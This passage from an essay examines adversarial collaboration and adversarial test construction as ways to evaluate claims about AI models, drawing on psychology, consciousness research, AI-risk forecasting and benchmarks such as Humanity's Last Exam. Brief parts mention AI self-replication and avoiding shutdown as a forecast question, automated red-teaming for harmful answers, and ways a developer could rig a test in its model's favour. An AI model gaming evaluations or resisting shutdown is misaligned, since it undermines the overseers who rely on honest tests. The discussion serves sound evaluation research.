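Kahneman's prediction about "and are" was correct in the first experiment. The effect also persisted with "who are", which both men had expected to remove it. A second story, about a bohemian named James, produced no conjunction effect with any wording. Hertwig suspected that the fillers were interfering and used his extra experiment to remove them. The effect then disappeared with both "and are" and "who are", as he had originally predicted. Kahneman used his extra experiment to add more fillers and make students rank all the groups before estimating them. The effect came back, this time for both Linda and James.

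Nobody had predicted that the fillers would matter so much, and Kahneman and Hertwig explained it differently. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the idea that the word "and" was to blame. He thought students stopped to analyze a description when they saw it alone, whereas fillers encouraged them to compare stereotypes. Hertwig agreed that ambiguity mattered less when there were fillers, but he thought it explained the second experiment well and should not be ruled out yet. He also noticed that the estimate for bank tellers had fallen by a third between the second and third experiments, while the estimate for "and are" had barely changed. He argued that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the right fillers.

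Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, repeated the work. According to the replication database FORRT, they found the effect for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but no effect for James. This favors Kahneman on the original question, although the James result suggests that the effect is less general than it looks from the Linda story.

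### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, at the front. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters believe the relevant network lies mainly at the back of the brain.

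Leading supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. The group published its design in February 2023 (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*). It published the results in *Nature* in April 2025 (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*).

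The researchers showed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes to 256 people for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Only the neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. For the two kinds of scan, they tuned their methods on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

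| Question | Workspace theory's prediction | Integrated information theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The front is necessary | Mainly the back, and the front adds nothing | Both areas revealed the kind of image, but almost only the back revealed which way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back | Some steady activity at the back, but no second burst at the front |
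| Which areas synchronize? | The front and the visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | No lasting synchrony at the back, and a brief link to the front only on a backup measure |

The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain recorded the predicted pattern, even though the same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere. Integrated information theory's worst result was the lack of lasting synchrony, but its supporters have a better excuse, because one of the main analyses had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

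The two camps had agreed on what would count as passing and failing, but the results did not produce a winner. Integrated information theory officially passed the test of steady activity because the rules required steady activity for only one feature of the image. Yet information about which way a face was turned faded after about half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen longer. The consortium had decided that some predictions mattered more than others, but it had no formula for combining the results. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs one. They present separate interpretations from the neutral researchers and each camp, and decline to give a verdict.

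PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes a "particularly low point in 2023", after the first results came out, when more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that the experiments had tested predictions about brain areas that did not follow from the theory's core ideas. Ferrante and colleagues concede part of this. They acknowledge that they could not test the mathematical core of either theory directly, and that a theorist could respond to a bad result by tying the theory to a different part of the brain. The theory's supporters had accepted the test, but its critics had not taken part in the agreement.

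Supporters of workspace theory have since published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026). Still, the collaboration has continued, and researchers from both camps helped design a further test on monkeys and mice, described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

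### Believers and skeptics test precognition

The Transparent Psi Project addressed a much simpler question. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show that people can sense the future. In one of them, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random only after the guess. Bem reported that people guessed right 53.07 percent of the time for erotic pictures, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

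Zoltan Kekecs, a psychologist, organized a replication in two stages, which his host university, ELTE, described in *BIAL Foundation for scientific research 2016/2017*. People who believed in psychic powers and people who did not had to agree on a design before the laboratories ran it. The supplement, *The Transparent Psi Project* (2023), includes rules for ending the negotiation. Without them, one stubborn participant could have prolonged it indefinitely. The team preregistered the study, ran pilots and brought in outside auditors.

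Kekecs and his colleagues reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023) that participants were right on 49.89 percent of 37,836 guesses. With that many guesses, the rate will usually fall within half a percentage point of 50 by chance alone, so an effect the size of Bem's would have been obvious.

Bem's claim was much easier to test than a theory of consciousness. There was one number to measure, everyone knew what it would be if the claim was false, and no one had to decide how to weigh three kinds of brain recording. A claim that a model fails fewer than 5 percent of a certain kind of task is closer to Bem's. Even for Bem's claim, though, the result did not end the argument. In *Transparent Psi Project*, an encyclopedia entry for the Society for Psychical Research, Kekecs reports continuing debate over whether the agreed design was a definitive test.

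### A disagreement about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven thought it very unlikely, and nine of these were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events. The other eleven were worried. They were mostly AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the field well.

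*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report on the project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the first group skeptics. They were skeptical about catastrophe, not about AI's abilities. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The worried group's median was 88 percent.

The participants talked for eight weeks on a forum and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. They tried to summarize each other's views, then looked for a "crux", an event by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of these and detailed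 ones on four.

Neither group changed its views much. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

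The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent.

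A little arithmetic shows why such questions are hard to find. If P is the chance that the answer to a question is yes, then

expected gap = P × (gap after yes) + (1 − P) × (gap after no)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an informative question with two imaginary participants, one who puts the risk at 25 percent and another who puts it at 1 percent. Each gives their question a 20 percent chance of a yes. A yes would move the first participant to 6.2 percent and the second to 3.37 percent, while a no would move them to 29.7 and 0.41 percent. If both are considering the same question, the expected gap between their estimates is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as their initial gap.

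The same is true for any numbers. If your forecasts are consistent, the forecasts you expect to make later must average out to the one you make now. So two people can expect an answer to bring them closer together, on average, only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Hertwig and Kahneman met this condition when they settled on "and are". The two AI groups often did not, because they disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030.

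The groups also found different things informative. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would turn out. The skeptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments, said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

An earlier tournament run by the same institute ended in much the same way. Over four months, neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, although they had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well. Sometimes both were wrong in the same direction. For example,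 the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but models reached that standard in July 2025.

### Convincing the opponent

"People don't change their minds," Kahneman said in his lecture, and he included himself. Some forty years earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed experiments to refute her theory, and she agreed beforehand that the results he expected would contradict it. When he got those results, she found a clever way to reconcile them with her theory within minutes. Then she designed a test of his theory and got the result she expected, and he found a way to reconcile it with his.

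An unwelcome result makes people better at defending their theories. Kahneman joked that it adds 15 points to their IQ. Before the result, they reason forward from the theory and struggle to think of the extra assumption that would save it. Once they know the result, they can work backward and find that assumption much more easily. People who go back on their commitments are therefore usually sincere, and the arbiter's notes won't stop them. But everyone else can use the notes to see that the explanation came after the result.

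The survey by Isch and colleagues is slightly more hopeful. They heard from 29 scholars who had joined 13 adversarial collaborations. Asked whether either side had shifted its views, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. But no one said the results had favored the opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. The figures also probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers contacted 87 people and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

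Isch and colleagues, who include Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, both prominent advocates of the method, argue that it is worthwhile anyway because it improves the research. Most of the scholars rated their joint study above their other work, and none rated it below. One said that having to justify every choice had exposed some that another team would find arbitrary. Arbiters reported that the teams, working alone, would have made decisions that led to confident results contradicting each other. Of the 29 scholars, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only in the right circumstances.

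These are people's opinions of their own work, and nobody checked whether their findings hold up better than other findings. But Kahneman's explanation of why the research improves is plausible. Researchers tend to choose experiments they expect to support their theory, often without realizing it, while an opponent pushes for experiments that might contradict it. Kahneman came to think that the ideal outcome may be for both sides to be wrong about something, as he and Hertwig were, since neither was going to concede and both theories had weaknesses to expose.

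### Convincing everyone else

A regulator or a customer has no theory to defend, so a joint test could convince them even if it changes neither opponent's mind. There is little evidence on whether it does. Isch and colleagues surveyed participants and Ferrante and colleagues measured brain activity, so neither study measured whether the results convinced outside readers.

The anecdotes are mixed. After the Cogitate results came out, people who rejected the premise of the test published an open letter. The Transparent Psi Project produced a clear answer, but far fewer people seem to have heard it than heard Bem's original claim, which he had discussed on national television. The Skeptic's article *The Transparent Psi Project* asked where all the headlines were. An agreed test can't convince people who never hear the result, and a failed claim about precognition is less exciting than a successful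 one.

One finding from the AI risk project suggests that the two goals overlap. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because when someone you trust changes their mind, it suggests they have learned something important. If so, one well-known skeptic's public concession may persuade other skeptics more than the test result itself. It would also matter which skeptics the developer invites, because a concession from someone other skeptics don't respect would tell them very little.

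### What carries over to tests of AI models

The parties to an AI test can adopt written predictions almost unchanged, and researchers have already recorded forecasts before some AI trials. Each side would write down the failure rate it expects and what it would conclude from a higher or lower one. If both sides write down the same number, then by the arithmetic above they should look for another test. In the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic's supporters and critics might both have predicted that a small model could spot a flaw when shown the few relevant lines of code. They would probably have disagreed about whether it could find the flaw by searching the whole program, so that would have been the better test.

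Both sides should also write down, before the test, what would lead them to discount a result. A developer might say that it would discount a failure if the harness crashed, and a skeptic might say that they would discount a pass if the test items had leaked. Kahneman's experience suggests that neither will think of everything, but an objection someone raised before the test deserves more weight than one they raised after seeing an unfavorable result.

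Agreed failure criteria can also work for AI evaluations, as long as the parties agree on how to combine them. The Cogitate researchers knew what each result would mean for each prediction, but not what all the results together would mean for a theory. A developer and a skeptic could easily have the same problem if a model passes on Python code and fails on C, or passes with one harness and fails with another. They need to decide in advance whether the claim is about the average, the worst category or every category.

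The fillers in the Linda experiments seemed a minor detail of the setup but decided the result, much as the amount of surrounding code did when Semgrep repeated Fort's tests of small models. Neither side can foresee every such detail, so it makes sense to keep the rule that each may request one more experiment. Running another experiment is far easier with AI than with people, because a tester can give the same model the same item with one detail changed, whereas Mellers needed a new group of students each time.

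Adversarial collaboration usually moves too slowly for testing AI models. More than two years passed between the publication of the Cogitate design and the article in *Nature*. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month after the design came out and o3 in the month the results appeared, so an AI test on that schedule would have produced results about a model that few people still used. The developer must therefore keep the version named in the claim available until both sides have had their extra experiment. Even then, a skeptic who loses can say that the result applies only to that model, and a developer who loses can say that the next model has fixed the problem. Both objections may well be right, and neither was available in the dispute over the Linda problem.

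In AI evaluations, unlike in psychology, one side owns what is being tested, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Hertwig could give students the Linda problem without Kahneman's permission. A skeptic who wants to test an unreleased model needs the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw. The developer also has much more to lose than a professor does, since a bad result could delay a product.

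Under the 2001 rules, a side that walks out can't suppress the results, because the arbiter holds the data and may publish without that side. In a test of an AI model, this protects only the results the arbiter already has. A developer that sees the test going badly could cut off access before the worst items run. To prevent this, the two sides could agree at the start that any item the developer stops from running counts as a failure, though the 2001 rules don't include this provision.

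## What people submit when asked for items a model will fail

Once the two sides have agreed on a claim and a design, the skeptics have to supply the items. There is good evidence about what people write when asked to make a model fail, because researchers have been paying crowdworkers to do it since about 2019, using a method called adversarial data collection. A person writes an item and the model answers it at once. If the model gets it wrong, other people check the writer's answer, and the researchers keep the item if the checkers agree with the writer.

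Most of these writers had no strong views about AI and wanted the bonus. They also saw the model's answer immediately, whereas a skeptic who nominates an item has to predict the failure. But both groups are looking for failures, and the results show how doing so changes the items people write.

### From Adversarial NLI to the Inverse Scaling Prize

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the method to test natural language inference (NLI), in which a model classifies a statement about a passage as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and a target answer, and had five tries (ten in later rounds) to write a statement that the model would misclassify. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. Asked for a correct statement, the writer wrote that the crowd believed they knew the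 goose's name, and the model classified it as "neither".

After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the collected items and used it as the next target. The first target was BERT, a language model from Google, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models, a stronger variant of BERT.

| Round | Target | Items on which the model disagreed with the writer | Failures that checkers confirmed | Median tries |
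|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 2 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 4 |
| 3 | Retrained RoBERTa models, more varied passages | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4 |

In the second and third rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent failures. A skeptic's list of failures therefore deserves little weight until someone else has checked it.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to reading comprehension. Writers asked a question about a passage and highlighted the answer, and they won if the model's answer overlapped too little with theirs. They won 59 percent of the time against an older model called BiDAF, 47 percent against BERT and 44 percent against RoBERTa.

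These figures suggest a targeting factor of roughly 4. RoBERTa missed the exact answer on 13.1 percent of ordinary questions in the same format. Other people could answer about 83 percent of the questions it failed in the contest, so the writers found a valid failure on roughly 36 percent of their attempts. The odds of failure are therefore 0.57 for the writers' questions and 0.15 for ordinary ones. The true factor is probably higher, because the contest did not count near misses as failures. The same calculation for the first round of Adversarial NLI gives a factor of only 1.5 to 2.4, depending on which ordinary test set is used. Crowdworkers are better than chance at finding failures, but not always by much, even when they can see the model's answers.

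In 2021, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues turned the method into a public web platform, described in *Dynabench*. It started with four tasks: inference, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Checkers had confirmed model failures on 33 to 44 percent of the items, depending on the task. Kiela and colleagues argued that a model's worst-case performance matters more than its average if people will rely on it in critical systems.

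The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from 2022 to 2023, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a more ambitious goal than finding single failures. The organizers awarded eleven prizes, all in the lowest tier. In one winning task, the model was given several bets in which the sensible choice had paid off, and then had to judge whether a foolish bet that happened to win was a good decision. Larger models were more likely to answer that it was.

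Jason Wei and colleagues at Google soon ran the eleven tasks on a model trained with about five times as much computing power (*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, 2022). The downward trend held on only four. On six, performance fell as models grew and then rose again, and on one it simply rose. The earlier failures were real, but predicting from them that still larger models would do even worse would have been wrong on seven of the eleven tasks.

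### How the goal changes the questions

The clearest evidence on what people choose to write comes from Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 people to write questions about the same set of Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another tried to fool the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote ordinary questions without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each success, so they could double their pay.

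The groups wrote different kinds of questions. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 of 1,130 chosen at random from the BERT group's questions and 50 of 1,130 that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, and the writers noticed and tried something else.

A little under half of the drop came from what people chose to write, and the rest came from keeping only the questions the model failed. The protocol for skeptic-chosen tests prevents this filtering, since a nominated item stays in the pool whether or not the model would fail it, but it can't remove the effect of people's choices, because skeptics will also avoid what they think the model does well.

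How the questions changed depended partly on which model people were trying to beat. In samples of 100 questions, 7 of the ordinary questions involved numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of those the BERT group wrote. The ELECTRA group's questions showed no such increase. Some people also wrote puzzles about the numbers in a passage rather than its meaning, although the instructions forbade questions about the passage's structure. The checkers removed most of these, but a few reached the final data.

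The study mostly examines the effects of training models on such questions. Models trained on them usually did better on other adversarial tests and worse on a range of ordinary ones. This fits the finding that adversarial questions are a skewed sample of the task, though it doesn't show that they make a bad test.

One remedy is to have people edit an existing item instead of inventing one. Kiela and colleagues tried this for sentiment by giving some writers a sentence from a real review to alter. The altered sentences had more varied language than those written from scratch. Skeptics of a coding model could start from real bug reports and change details in ways they expect to make the model fail, which would also help keep their items within the scope of the claim being tested.

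### Two equally good models, ranked wrongly

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and models A and B each fail 100 of them. They fail 40 of the same tasks. The models are equally good, but their scores depend on which tasks the tester keeps:

| Tasks kept | Number of tasks | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Those A fails | 100 | 0% | 60% |
| Those B fails | 100 | 60% | 0% |
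| Those either model fails | 160 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Those both models fail | 40 | 0% | 0% |

If the tester keeps only the tasks that A fails, A must score zero, and B's score depends only on how many of A's failures it shares:

B's score = 1 − (failures shared with A) / (A's failures)

A model that is worse overall than both A and B can still outscore them on the tasks that A fails. Suppose model C fails 150 of the 1,000 tasks but shares only 20 failures with A. It will score 80 percent on the 100 tasks that A fails, well ahead of B. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such tests reward models for being different, even if they are no better. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to train the target model, so that its own model makes different mistakes.

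Bartolo and colleagues found something similar with a real model when they retrained BERT on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original had failed every question in the set collected against it, by design, but the retrained copies got 19.7 percent exactly right on average. The copies were not meaningfully better than the original, so some of the failures in every such collection are due to chance in how one version of the model was trained.

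Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary data. RoBERTa did better on a standard inference test, scoring 90.8 percent to BERT's 86.7. It also did better on the first-round items, which writers had aimed at BERT, scoring 47.6 percent to BERT's 0. But on the third-round items, which writers had aimed at RoBERTa models, it scored 22.1 percent to BERT's 28.8. Both third-round scores are below the 33 percent that guessing would give.

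Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They applied an automatic filter to four existing test sets instead of asking people to write items. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items and removes the items that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few easy items are left.

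A model tested on a set filtered with its own base model nearly always fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and never rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On one of the inference tests, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent before filtering, but none scored above 45 percent after filtering with the strongest model. With all the scores in a narrow range just above chance, a few items could change the order, so some of the reordering was probably noise.

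The filter also favored items whose answers people disagreed about. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They saw signs of the same bias against the target in human-written sets. That evidence is much weaker, because only two of the models used to collect those sets were among their 18.

The table above suggests that models can be compared fairly by keeping every task that at least one of them fails. Removing the tasks that all the models pass takes the same number of successes from each, so it can't change their ranking. Keeping only the tasks that all of them fail doesn't work, because every model used for the selection then scores zero and any newcomer looks better (Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions in roughly this way).

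In practice nobody finds all the failures, so testers have to search equally hard for failures in each model. Bowman and Dahl suggest a competition that measures how difficult it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Kiela and colleagues recommend targeting several models with different designs and adding items collected without any model.

Skeptics who nominate items without seeing the results can still distort a comparison, though less than those who see them. Suppose two models each fail 10 percent of ordinary tasks, and a skeptic's items have a targeting factor of 4 for the model they know well and 2 for the other. The first will fail about 31 percent of the items and the second about 18 percent. This distortion matters a great deal if the developer claims that its model is safer than a rival's or that a new version is better than the old one, but not if the claim concerns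 only one model and readers know its targeting factor.

Bowman and Dahl point out that searching for a model's failures can leave whole skills out of a test because the model has already mastered them. If a later version loses one of those skills, the test won't show it. For this reason, Kiela and colleagues advise testers to keep the items from every earlier round, along with good ordinary test sets.

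### Twenty rounds instead of three

Defenders of adversarial data collection reply that much of the damage comes from stopping too early. If researchers keep updating the model, writers have to stop targeting weaknesses it has overcome and look for new ones. Over many rounds, their items might cover most of the task.

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this over 20 rounds. They used only ten passages so that the model could improve quickly. In each round, one group of writers tried to fool a model that the researchers updated each round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group produced 550 statements per round. The researchers then trained models on each group's statements and compared the models on about 980 statements that experts had written without trying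 to fool any particular model.

Training on ordinary items gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth round, the model trained on items collected against an updated target made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary items, and it also did better than the one trained on items collected against a fixed target. The items collected against the updated target had more varied vocabulary and grammar than the ordinary ones, and fewer accidental clues to the answer.

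This is good evidence against the claim that adversarial writers always produce a narrow set of oddities. But Wallace and colleagues measured how useful the items were for training, and items can be useful for training without making a fair test. Their result also depends on changing the model, whereas a test of a developer's claim has to keep the model fixed. People facing the fixed model kept fooling it at about the same rate for all 20 rounds, so they had no need to look for a new weakness. Skeptics testing a fixed version will be similarly tempted to submit many variations on one trick, and the organizers will have to limit these.

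### When models write the hard questions

Researchers have also used models to find failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test cases to draw harmful answers from another. More recent systems also search for ordinary mistakes, such as errors in legal reasoning. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an evaluator model studies a target model. The target first answers an ordinary benchmark and shows its reasoning. The evaluator reads a sample of the target's right and wrong answers, proposes a hypothesis about its weaknesses and writes a new question to test the hypothesis. A third model judges whether the question is valid and difficult enough. The system also rejects questions that are too similar to earlier ones, then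 uses the feedback to try again.

The evaluators found some recognizable weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had trouble with legal clauses that contained several exceptions and conditions. In another experiment, the target had to give probabilities for future events, and the researchers checked whether they were consistent. If A and B are two events, a consistent forecaster's answers should satisfy

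P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

The tested models' inconsistency scores were about twice as high on questions written by Llama 3.1 70B as on the original benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger evaluator, found more inconsistency, with GPT-4o scoring 0.33 on Llama's questions and 0.62 on DeepSeek-R1's. These scores, like the failure rate on a human skeptic's questions, depend on both who wrote the questions and which model answered them.

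Questions aimed at a strong model were usually hard for weaker models too, so many of them seem to have been difficult in general. Forecasting was an exception. Questions aimed at o1-mini were easier for other models than Brown and colleagues expected. They suspect this was because o1-mini was a weak forecaster.

The judge model rejected between 40 and 70 percent of the proposed questions, depending on the subject, and the similarity check removed another 20 to 50 percent. To check the judge, the researchers asked 20 people to review 20 questions. The majority agreed with the judge every time, but the reviewers agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time on average. One published question asks what shape a falling raindrop has, and the options include "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes". Small drops are round and larger ones flatten into a bun-like shape, so both answers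 are defensible. Twenty questions are too few to show how often the judge accepts such ambiguous items.

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) avoids relying on a judge by using questions that a computer can mark. Models take turns writing short programs and asking one another what each program would output. Running the program gives the right answer, and the model that wrote it supplies nine wrong ones. Every player, including the question's author, then answers. The software asks each player several times with the options in different orders, because models are sensitive to the order. A player can't submit a question too similar to one it has already asked, which limits variations on one trick.

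Six models played 50 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4 finished clearly ahead. Gould and colleagues also ranked all six using only the questions written by the four weaker models. Adding questions from the two stronger models, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, barely changed the order. Weak models can help test strong ones here because they don't need to know the answers. It is less clear that they could on a task where the question writer has to supply the answer.

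The game also showed how an interested party can choose questions that favor itself. When the researchers kept only questions that the player who wrote them could answer reliably, players generally did better on their own questions than on other players'. Part of this advantage comes from the filter, which removes questions the writer fails but keeps those its rivals fail. This is the same mistake as keeping only the questions one model fails, except that it favors the model. A developer could use this method to build a test that looks difficult but that its own model passes.

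SKATE's main limitation is that a model can solve every question by running the program if it can run code, as many current systems routinely do. Gould and colleagues also acknowledge that all the players might share a blind spot, in which case none of them would write a question that exposed it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has models criticize one another's questions and answers, which allows it to include questions that a program can't mark.

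### What a machine skeptic adds and lacks

A machine skeptic can repeat the same search on every model under comparison, with the same instructions and budget. This makes it much easier to search equally hard for each model's failures, and to estimate the targeting factor by comparing the skeptic's questions with random ones. A machine skeptic is also cheap, whereas each confirmed item in Adversarial NLI cost about a dollar and took a human writer several minutes to produce. Once a machine skeptic is working, its operator can collect thousands of candidates and rerun the search whenever the developer releases a new version.

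An automated evaluator has no reputation at stake, so its failure to break a model is less likely to persuade other critics than a well-known skeptic's concession. A developer could also pick a weak evaluator, or one trained on much the same data as the developer's model and likely to miss the same things. The skeptics should therefore choose the evaluator and its budget, just as they would choose their own items.

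A human skeptic could also use a machine to propose hundreds of candidate items, then nominate the best. But the skeptic might first run all the candidates on the model under test and nominate only those it fails. This would bring back the distortion from the example with models A and B, and readers couldn't detect it. To prevent this, the rules could require skeptics to look for failures using other models or an earlier version of the model under test. Skeptics who do use the model under test should at least disclose how many candidates they tried.

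## Checking that a nominated item is fair

Broken items are among the most reliable ways to make a model fail. A model that knows the subject will fail an item with a wrong answer key, and any person or model will fail a puzzle with no solution. The fairness check should remove such items. Two well-known disputes over AI tests show what happens when that check is missing or not thorough enough.

### Why broken items pile up among the failures

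Suppose skeptics submit 100 questions and 5 of them have a wrong answer key. A good model answers 90 percent of the other 95 correctly, so on average it fails 9.5 of them. It is also marked wrong on the 5 with a wrong key, unless it makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If the organizers keep only the failures, about a third of the remaining questions (5 of 14.5) have a wrong key, compared with 5 percent of the original set.

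In general, if b is the share of broken items among all candidates and f is the model's failure rate on the sound ones, then

broken share of failures = b / (b + (1 − b) × f)

The problem gets worse as models improve, because the sound failures disappear and the broken items stay.

| Model's failure rate on sound items | Sound failures per 100 candidates | Wrong-keyed items | Broken share of failures |
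|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| 2% | 1.9 | 5 | 72% |

The protocol for skeptic-chosen tests has no such filter, so only 5 percent of its pool would be broken. But a third of the failures that skeptics announce afterwards would still be false, and the good model would pass less often. A draw of 20 items would include at least one broken item 64 percent of the time, making a perfect score impossible. Even under the rule from the earlier worked example, which allows four failures, the good model would pass only 91 percent of the time instead of 98.5 percent.

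If reviewers catch four of the five broken items and wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones, the share of failures that come from broken items falls from 34 percent to 10 percent.

Broken items can also favor the developer. If the claim is that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack, the model is certain to fail a hacking task that nobody could complete, perhaps because the target server was misconfigured, and that failure will count in the claim's favor. For claims like this one, the skeptics need the fairness check more than the developer does.

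### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* almost entirely from questions that AI models had got wrong. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Before contributors submitted a question, software tried it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

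*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and that about 13,000 questions stumped the models. Reviewers narrowed these down to 6,000 candidates and then to 2,500 public questions, plus a private set. The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organizers did not expect them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. A reviewer can tell in that time whether a question is clear, but can rarely solve a graduate-level problem.

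The filter made this light review risky. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys, and all of those stumped the models, they would have made up 16 percent of the questions that reached the reviewers.

FutureHouse, an outside research organization, soon checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI-assisted analysis. It concluded that about 29 percent had answers that were misleading or that conflicted with the published literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

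The organizers' own figures are lower. Before the release, they had experts examine 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems, and then had experts examine another 200. The question writers could answer objections. Phan and colleagues estimate from this that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers. After the outside criticism, they ran a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18 percent. The figure would have been 25 percent if they had counted every question on which at least one expert dissented, a method they say is close to the one the critics used.

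They defend the stricter standard of proof with examples. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial fact, such as the contents of a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which reviewers can't easily look up, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are good reasons not to treat disagreement as error. But if specialists can't agree on the answer even after hearing from the question's author, a model that gives the other answer hasn't clearly failed.

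The organizers also opened a bug bounty for serious errors, recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full, and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

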